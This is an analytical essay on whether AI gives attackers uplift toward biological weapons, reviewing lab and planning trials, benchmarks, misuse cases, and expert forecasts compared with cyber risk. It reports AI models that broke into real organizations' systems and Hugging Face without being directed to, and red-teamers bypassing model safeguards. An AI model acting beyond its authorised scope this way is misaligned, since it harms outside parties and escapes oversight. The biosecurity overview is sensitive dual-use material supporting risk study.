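AI greatly improves untrained people's performance on written questions and plans, but in the largest trial in a real laboratory, it made no clear difference to how many of them finished the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held participants back. A biological attack using AI is therefore probably a nearer danger now than it was then, but nobody has shown that AI can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen from start to finish, and nobody could safely test this. The best evidence that people want such help is about trained scientists with links to states.

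### What a quiz, a plan and an experiment can show

The simplest way to test a model is to ask it questions and compare its answers with those of experts. This doesn't show whether someone who knows little biology could ask the right questions or would notice a wrong answer.

A planning trial compares people with and without AI, so it measures uplift directly, but it tests only written plans, which can look sound and still fail. In a laboratory trial, people have to carry out the work, so bad advice and poor technique can both make them fail.

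Even a laboratory trial leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. The organizers supply the room, equipment and materials, and use harmless substitutes for dangerous agents. Participants don't have to produce anything in quantity or release it. If they succeeded, the trial would show that AI had lowered one obstacle, but a failure would show only that those people couldn't overcome it with the models they used.

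### Questions and computer work

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in laboratory work. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialties. Anthropic found that Claude went from below the expert level on this test to comfortably above it within about a year. When SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every expert score on the organization's knowledge tests.

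These scores are weaker evidence about laboratory work than they seem. The virologists who scored 22.1% can still do virology, so the test must leave out much of what makes someone good at it.

Results of this kind feed into the Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. SecureBio's dashboard for the index covers more than three years of models from nine companies. But a rising score doesn't show how much more likely a person is to succeed in the lab.

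The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2025, found similar results. In two years of testing more than 30 systems, the best models scored up to 60% higher than biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting questions. The experts got 44% on the troubleshooting questions, so the best model must have scored a little over 80%.

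The institute also found that models struggled to complete all the computer-based steps of designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The models could find the necessary sequences online even when the instructions didn't name them, but they made mistakes such as joining the parts in the wrong order. EconoTimes cited this finding in October 2026 alongside the MI5 chief's warning about biological weapons, but the finding covers only models released by October 2025.

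Later models do better on parts of this work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on computer tasks that had previously needed experienced biologists. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* explains that the comparison group was biologists with doctorates who could also program. The agents consistently matched or beat them on well-documented procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that called for creativity and could not yet automate the whole process. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a commentary on research at RAND, describes further progress in turning a digital design into working DNA.

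Experts have gone further with specialized biological models. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) discusses an experiment in which two models wrote complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers chose 285 of about 700,000 designs and made them in the laboratory. Sixteen worked, and some of those attacked bacteria more effectively than the natural virus used as the example.

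About 6% of the designs that experts selected produced working viruses, and the experiment used a simple virus that can't infect people. The result shows that AI can design working viruses not found in nature, which matters for the worst case. Because the researchers selected the designs and did the laboratory work themselves, the experiment doesn't establish whether a novice could do the same.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that the gap between experts and novices may narrow in computational work. Agents can increasingly run specialized design tools for people who would not know how to use them. They also let experts test many more designs, so they could make novices more capable and experts more dangerous.

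### Plans written with AI

In the best-known early planning trial, published in 2024, RAND asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, lists the result as no significant uplift, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

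OpenAI tested GPT-4 around the same time on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and also found gains too small to be statistically significant. Both studies tested models from 2023, and RAND's teams used public versions that refused some of their requests. People still cite the results as evidence that AI gives attackers little help.

By 2025 the results had changed. In the Anthropic planning trials described earlier, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. With AI, their odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

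Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the AI group did. AISI graded the instructions on a ten-point scale and checked that the scale was meaningful by trying some AI-written instructions in a laboratory. A plan rated feasible therefore does more than sound plausible, but someone still has to be able to follow it.

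*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested a wider range of computer-based biology work. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer technical tasks that took up to 13 hours, according to Scale AI, an AI company that worked on the study. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

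Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, perhaps because the novices asked poor questions or overruled good answers. This limits how much AI helps today. It will matter less for digital work as agents do more of it without supervision, but just as much in a laboratory, where a person still has to do the physical work.

AI also helps people who already know the subject. In a planning trial that Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with only the internet. Graders found no plan fully workable. Experts start much closer to a weapon than novices do, so a modest improvement might be enough for them to build one.

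A trial from November 2026 seems to conflict with evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compared novices using the company's new model, Beam, with novices using an existing model, Kimi K3. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help with a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the sample was small and one participant's result was far from the others, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its main comparison was also between two AI models, so it is better evidence of whether Beam adds to the existing danger than of how large that danger is.

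### The largest laboratory trial

The first laboratory trials were very small. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign that Claude helped, partly because everyone did surprisingly well. The results of a ten-person trial in 2025 favored AI, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block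 dangerous biological requests.

The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

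The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

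Too few people finished for the trial to rule out substantial uplift. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with completion rates this low would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%.

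Small gains at each step can matter more than they seem, because making a weapon requires many steps to go right. The table assumes that a person has a 50% chance of success at each step, and that AI multiplies this by 1.42, the trial's central estimate, to give 71%.

| Steps that must all succeed | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 1.4-fold |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36% | 2.9-fold |
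| 5 | 3% | 18% | 5.8-fold |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 33-fold |

In a ten-step process, AI makes success 33 times as likely, but a person using it still fails 97% of the time, so people who accept the same estimate can disagree about whether it is alarming. The calculation assumes that AI helps equally at every step and that the steps are independent. The trial provides no direct evidence that AI's help compounds across the steps, since about as many people finished the core tasks without AI as with it.

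### Why AI helped so little

One explanation is that the participants lacked hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see someone do the work. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Within the AI group, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

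*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, based on a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. The researchers went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and examined how participants chose the right pieces of DNA from a list, a step that takes no manual skill.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached that stage as having chosen correctly, because they had asked for the right pieces. But many had also asked for other pieces. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 people began the physical work with an approach that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count would imply a success rate of 21%.

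Bad advice therefore seems to have been an important obstacle alongside inexperience, and developers can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people had begun with a workable approach and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

That figure is probably too high. The people who got the choice right may also have been better at lab work, and this was only one of the three core tasks. Still, given the analysis, the trial is poor evidence that today's models would help as little.

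AISI thinks novices can do more with AI. In its internal studies, novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But AISI published no comparison with people who lacked AI, and the keenest participants may have both asked the model more questions and worked harder.

The next step is to repeat the Active Site trial with 2026 models. Nobody seems to have published one of that size yet, and Reflection said in November that its own laboratory trials were at an early stage. Until such a trial is published, estimates of how much current models help in the laboratory must be extrapolated from written tests and from an older generation of models.

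### The skeptics' case and the replies

Many skeptics put most weight on tacit skill, the subject of a December 2025 RAND report. More than 90% of Active Site's participants failed to complete the core tasks after eight weeks of practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic laboratory skills. They write for SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

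The trial partly supports both sides. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than expected. Only a small share, five untrained people, completed all three tasks without AI, but a determined attacker could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

Those five people did have a laboratory, however. An attacker would need to find or build one, obtain supplies without attracting attention and combine all the steps into a single project, none of which the trial tested. AI can advise on these problems but can't deliver supplies or handle samples, whereas hacking requires no comparable physical work. Automated laboratories might eventually do more of that work, but NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that laboratory robots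 are not yet widespread and still need human operators.

Skeptics also point out that few groups have tried to use biological weapons. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in Oregon with bacteria grown in its own laboratory, to keep people from voting. Hundreds fell ill, but nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, also tried to use biological agents, but its attempts failed and it turned to nerve gas. If organized groups with laboratories could not cause mass deaths this way, an individual with a chatbot seems unlikely to.

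The two cults' cases show that trained scientists and a laboratory do not guarantee success, which should temper any forecast based only on a model's knowledge. Expert advice might have been what Aum Shinrikyo lacked, but nobody can test that. Two cases are also too few to show how often a better-informed group would succeed.

Skeptics also point to existing controls. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so has become much harder for biological requests. Its experts needed ten minutes with one leading model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. A novice would presumably need far longer, but open-weight models lack this protection.

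Synthesis screening is a second check, but it is incomplete. Britain's screening guidance remains voluntary, according to EconoTimes. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes the first serious bipartisan US bill to make screening mandatory.

Developers of specialized biological tools can also withhold their models or publish only part of how they work. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a RAND researcher's similar proposal to let only legitimate scientists see the data most open to misuse. AI may weaken this kind of control by re-creating the tools from limited public information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can do this. The underlying paper, *ReproBAIT* (2026), found that agents could reproduce some functions well but that none clearly reproduced the most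 complex tools, so for now, withholding information still works for at least those tools.

### The research Anthropic found on its platform

Trials show what people could do with AI, but not who wants to use it to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives some evidence about this, describing five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of such weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

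In May 2026, the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, more dangerous. Such research can help develop vaccines and treatments as well as weapons. The application suggested that the scientists were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

Anthropic found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Many were virologists, with ties to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities, but the service was running again within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results.

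In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu, but Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the plan focused on making the virus weaker. The last two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins as part of state-supported programs, and one told Claude to keep descriptions vague in official progress reports.

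Anthropic doesn't know what any of this research was for. Speaking about the chikungunya case, it told The New York Times, "What we don’t know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." It does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The scientists may not know either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic science or defense work.

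Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" regularly get around its controls to use Claude for sensitive research, but "not of the imminence" of an attack. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### State scientists and lone attackers

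Unlike the novices in most of the trials, the people in Anthropic's cases already had training, and at least some had laboratories and dangerous samples, so the physical bottleneck that stops an amateur hardly affected them. Claude mainly helped them work faster on tasks such as literature reviews, analyses and drafts. The novice trials are therefore weak evidence about how much AI helps a state program, and a finding of no uplift for undergraduates doesn't show that states would gain little.

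The cases are weak evidence about lone attackers. Anthropic selected them as examples, and its 30-day review looked specifically at state institutions, so the review would not have found a lone amateur. The filters are also likely to immediately stop someone who openly asks for help with a weapon. The report shows state-linked scientists want this help, but not how many amateurs do.

A lone attacker may have little to lose but still has to acquire skills, materials and a laboratory. A state can acquire all of these, but it risks retaliation and the spread of disease among its own people. Better AI could make an attack by a lone attacker feasible sooner by teaching skills, and could make an attack by a state more harmful by helping experts design worse agents.

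Defenses that work against a lone attacker may do little against a state, and vice versa. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a policy analysis with nine layers of defense concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state. Filters and synthesis screening help cut off information and materials. Anthropic's cases suggest that AI companies can also contribute to deterrence, because they sometimes see research that a government would rather keep hidden.

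## What experts and forecasters have estimated

No published study seems to have asked the same panel to estimate both the chance of a cyberattack and the chance of a biological attack causing a given amount of harm by a given date. Researchers have questioned AI specialists, biologists, superforecasters and national security officials, but they either combined the two dangers or asked something different about each. The estimates therefore can't show whether cyberattacks have displaced biological weapons as the nearest catastrophic risk. They are more useful on narrower questions, such as how much biosecurity experts think AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic.

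### One figure for weapons and cyberattacks

Saeri and colleagues surveyed the largest panel, 272 experts from 37 countries, between September and November 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

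For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments carried on as before, and a 12% chance if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. If the danger were the same every year, these chances would be about 4.6% and 2.5% a year. The researchers deliberately kept their description of the second scenario brief, so one expert may have pictured voluntary standards and another strict laws.

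The category covers malware, autonomous weapons, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the 21% can't be used to rank cyberattacks against biological weapons. It also overlaps with a neighboring category, "dangerous capabilities," which got 21.5% and includes both cyber offense and weapons development. Saeri and colleagues accept that AI help with a biological weapon could belong in either. Some hacking may also fall under other categories, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, lists fraud and attacks on AI systems as separate risks.

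Journalists have nevertheless used the survey to support alarm about each danger. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, and linked it to an OpenAI model's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach came months after the survey's last round, and nobody had directed the model to attack. The Axios column about AI leaders' private fear of an unstoppable pathogen cited the same survey. Readers can learn little about either danger from these citations. A $100 billion loss that killed nobody would also have counted as a catastrophe, as the first article explained further down.

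### What the average means

Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies." The 21% is a mean, which a few very worried people can pull upward. If eight of ten experts say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21%, although none of them gave an estimate near that. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the likelihood of catastrophic outcomes. Their 95% interval, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the mean might have moved with a different sample of similar experts, but not how likely the experts are to be right.

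The format may also have raised the figure, because someone with no idea of the answer who spread 100 points evenly over the five severity levels would put 20 on catastrophe. The experts' mean severity for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49, compared with 3 for an even spread, so they weren't simply doing that. Still, they put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks even with mitigation, including the risk that AI systems work less well for some groups of people than for others. That last estimate is hard to take literally unless the experts had in mind harm to rights or democracy, which the scale also covered.

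The survey's severity levels also have a gap that particularly affects cyberattacks. After testing the survey, the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but they left the level below ending at $10 billion. A worm that did $50 billion of damage would therefore fit neither level, and GovAI estimates that the worst plausible worms would do about that much damage or somewhat more.

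Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over people with a record of accurate forecasting, and they acknowledge that specialists in earlier research often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Some of the panel volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than most. The researchers note that their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms, but this is a loose check, since a platform estimate of 3% would pass it.

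### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology and the rest knew one of the two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

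| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on both AI and synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. At the threshold of 100,000 deaths, an increase from 0.3% to 1.5% raises expected deaths from 300 to 1,500 a year. These are minimums, because an epidemic that passed the threshold could kill far more people.

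The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the experts' estimate assumed that the best models had to stay closed, developers had made their protections hard to bypass, and major economies had made synthesis screening compulsory. In late 2026, anyone can download models only months behind the best ones, and the American bill on screening has stalled. The 0.4% is therefore what the experts thought policy could achieve, and is too low an estimate of the risk under current rules.

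Most of the study's participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The institute thought that models had probably also met a second condition, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

A model passing the test does not necessarily raise the forecast for 2028 to 1.5%. It would if the test score itself made an epidemic more likely, but the experts may have been imagining a model more capable than o3, and learning how early a model passed might have persuaded them that the test was a poor guide to danger. The Active Site trial gives some support to that last possibility, because AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the core work, and fewer finished than forecasters had expected. Experts have expected high test scores later than they came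 and overestimated what novices would manage in a laboratory, and no single correction would fix both mistakes. The institute does not seem to have repeated the survey since.

The question also goes beyond AI misuse to cover any epidemic that people cause, which on a plain reading could include one that began with a laboratory accident. Only the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects AI.

### A model of lone attackers

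A GovAI report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reaches similar figures with a different method. It combines historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events to estimate the chance that one person acting alone would cause an epidemic. It estimates that if an AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which the report equates to about $100 billion.

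Dividing 12,000 by the extra 0.85% gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The result therefore depends heavily on how deadly the attack would be, and there is almost no historical data for estimating that. The dollar figure implies a value of about $8 million per life.

GovAI estimates the added losses from computer worms at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. On these figures, the added harm from biology is roughly ten to a hundred times greater, even though a destructive worm is more likely. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring both dangers in the same unit, and it supports the view that biological weapons are the graver risk. But the two estimates are based on different improvements in AI, which may not arrive together, and the worm estimate excludes deaths.

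### Fewer forecasts of cyber catastrophe

No forecast of cyberattacks is as thorough as the epidemic study. The nearest equivalent is the small pilot survey on computer worms for GovAI. Righetti worked on both, but the two panels assessed different harms.

Former officials have been more willing to give dates. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said an attack on an unprecedented scale was certain: "Maybe one year, five years? We just don't know." He has had access to intelligence that most forecasters never see. But he didn't say how he would measure scale, so an attack only slightly worse than NotPetya would prove him right. His prediction is better evidence that a bad attack will happen soon than that it will be catastrophic.

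Questions on forecasting platforms have to be more exact, which is hard. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* covers events before 2030. A major outbreak among people, animals or crops would count, whether or not AI played a part. Because scientists may never prove where an outbreak came from, the organizers will rely on whether reputable sources find human engineering highly likely. A question about AI-enabled cyberattacks would be similarly hard to settle. For example, forecasters could disagree about whether the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions counted, because the government has not explained AI's part in it.

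*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast existential risks between June and October 2022, before the current generation of AI existed. Both groups thought biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The comparison did not include cyberattacks. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people or more, and there is no obvious way for a cyberattack to kill that many.

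### What security officials told one survey

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* asked one panel about both AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute, an American think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The survey began about three weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so hacking was prominent in the news throughout.

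Many respondents still saw biology as a concern. While 57% expected AI to tilt cybersecurity toward attackers in the near term, 52% said it favored attackers in biological and chemical weapons. The five-point gap means little because the sample was small, and each figure would have a margin of error of about nine points even if the institute had picked people at random. The figures also don't measure how much damage an attack would do.

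The panel's other answers give a better idea of which capability it thought had arrived. Of the panelists, 92% said current AI agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own faster than experts. Only 33% said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, though another 37% expected it to within two or three years. This supports the view that dangerous capability came first in cybersecurity. The comparison is imperfect because the cyber question was about a skill and the biological one was about a risk, and people may agree more readily that a model has a skill than that it raises a risk.

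The panel was also more hopeful about defense against cyberattacks than against biological and chemical weapons. Some 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains to cyber defenders, while only 12% thought that defense would keep pace with attack in biological and chemical weapons. These questions differ too, because only the second compares defense with attack, and someone could expect AI to help cyber defenders a great deal but help attackers more. Still, the answers fit the argument that software is easier to defend than people.

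The institute did not separate cyberattacks from biological weapons when it asked about catastrophe, which it defined as the deaths of at least 10 million people. Of the respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, which could include a war or an AI system that escaped human control. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who rarely think about AI might have answered differently.

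In open-ended answers, some panelists were alarmed by AI-designed pathogens, while others thought production and release were still the main obstacles. They also disagreed about whether small groups or state programs were the greater threat.

### Predictions about the first major terrorist attack

Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine a major AI-enabled terrorist attack in order to work out what might cause it. Their paper, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on October 15, 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. These predictions are more useful than general warnings because readers can check them later.

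Stephen Casper explained the paper's reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. A "major" attack must pass the SB 53 thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Casper grouped biological, chemical and cyber risks together as the ones that developers and government institutes mainly worry about. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

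That prediction doesn't distinguish between the two dangers, since a worm built with a downloaded model would fulfill it, and so would an epidemic planned with one. The low financial threshold makes it easier for a cyberattack to qualify, but the restriction to terrorism makes it harder. States and criminals have the most hacking experience, but an attack by a state at war might not count, and neither would one by criminals who only wanted money.

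The first big terrorist attack that uses AI may involve neither a cyberattack nor a biological weapon. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary," with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, according to a 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense. If terrorists used a chatbot to plan a bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would exceed the Belfer paper's threshold without being a cyber, biological or chemical attack.

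### Why the numbers don't fit together

The surveys differ in almost every respect that matters for a comparison.

| Survey | Respondents | Harm | Period | Treatment of the two dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or intangible equivalents | Late 2025 to 2030 | Combined |
| Williams and colleagues | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | Biology only |
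| Halstead and Righetti | 21 people, then 17 | Worm with at least $10 billion in damage | 2026 | Cyber only |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 security practitioners | At least 10 million deaths | By 2050 | Not separated |

Subtracting the epidemic estimate from the combined estimate for weapons and cyberattacks does not give a meaningful figure for cyberattacks. An epidemic risk of 1.5% a year adds up to about 7% over five years, which would leave about 14% of the combined 21% for cyberattacks and other weapons. But the 21% is a mean among AI specialists, while the 1.5% is a median among biologists and biosecurity experts who assumed a particular test result. The two estimates also use different thresholds. Even if they were comparable, the remainder would include nuclear weapons and armed drones.

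The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, discusses the two dangers separately, and its overview of misuse describes evidence instead of estimating probabilities. It reports that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, and that an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For biological weapons, the main evidence was the safeguards that developers had added in 2025 as a precaution against a possibility nobody could rule out. The observed use in cyberattacks is stronger evidence, and it supports the claim that cyber misuse is the nearer risk, but it does not show that cyber misuse would do more harm.

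A survey could easily ask about cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same way. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used the same scales to ask how likely several risks were in the next decade or two and how large their impact would be. One question covered major cyberattacks and another covered terrorists with AI weapons, but the examples of those weapons were cyberweapons and drones, so the answers can't be used as estimates for biological weapons. A better survey would ask separately about AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-enabled biological attacks, with the same deadline and at several levels of harm. Which danger respondents considered more likely might well depend on the level of harm. The survey would need cybersecurity experts, biologists and superforecasters, because few people know both fields well.

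More surveys of this kind would also add less evidence than the same number of independent surveys, because the same people appear in several of them. Casper, for example, is an author of the survey by Saeri and colleagues, and many of that survey's authors also served on its panel.

### Forecasts made in the middle of the news

After a vivid event, expert opinion can change faster than the danger does. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, the anthrax letters of October 2001 greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet. The letters killed five people and showed that such an attack was possible, but they came weeks after September 11, when officials were ready to believe that worse would follow.

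Mythos may have had a similar effect on opinion about hacking. The Institute for Security and Technology has no earlier survey to compare its results with, so nobody can tell how far its panel's views had moved. Saeri's panel and the respondents in the worm survey answered in 2025, before they could take Mythos into account, so their views on cyberattacks are out of date.

People can also err by inferring future risks only from past ones, which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the "Lucretius problem." This probably affects judgments of the two dangers differently. Cybersecurity experts have seen decades of attacks, nearly all of them limited and recoverable, so they may be slow to imagine anything worse. There have been very few deliberate biological attacks, so biologists may either dismiss the danger or reason from natural pandemics, which nobody designed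 to do harm.

Carpenter and colleagues think the deeper difficulty is that analysts have not imagined many of the possible disasters, so they cannot assign them probabilities. They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios as part of estimating the risk. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests putting this into practice by having the American government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. If insurers priced a computer worm and an epidemic in the same exercise, they would at least have to describe both in detail and express both in dollars, though the price of the epidemic would depend largely on the value they put on a life.

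## Whether worry about hacking is worry about autonomous AI agents

In the most publicized AI break-ins of summer 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real organizations' computers during tests of their hacking skill. No human attacker was behind the break-ins, and the developers had not meant the models to attack anyone outside the tests. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), the president of METR, an independent group that tests AI models, told a subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" that policymakers needed reliable facts about AI systems' observed behavior.

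Some of the alarm about AI hacking may therefore be about AI systems that act on their own. The incidents are good evidence that AI can break into real systems, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how people will use that ability. The argument that cyberattacks are the nearest form of catastrophic misuse would be almost as strong without them.

### Whose purpose the attack serves

An AI attack is misuse when a person wants it to happen. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a thief, probably after money, who broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up AI agents there. With very little supervision, the agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without an operator. This was still misuse because they were doing what the thief wanted.

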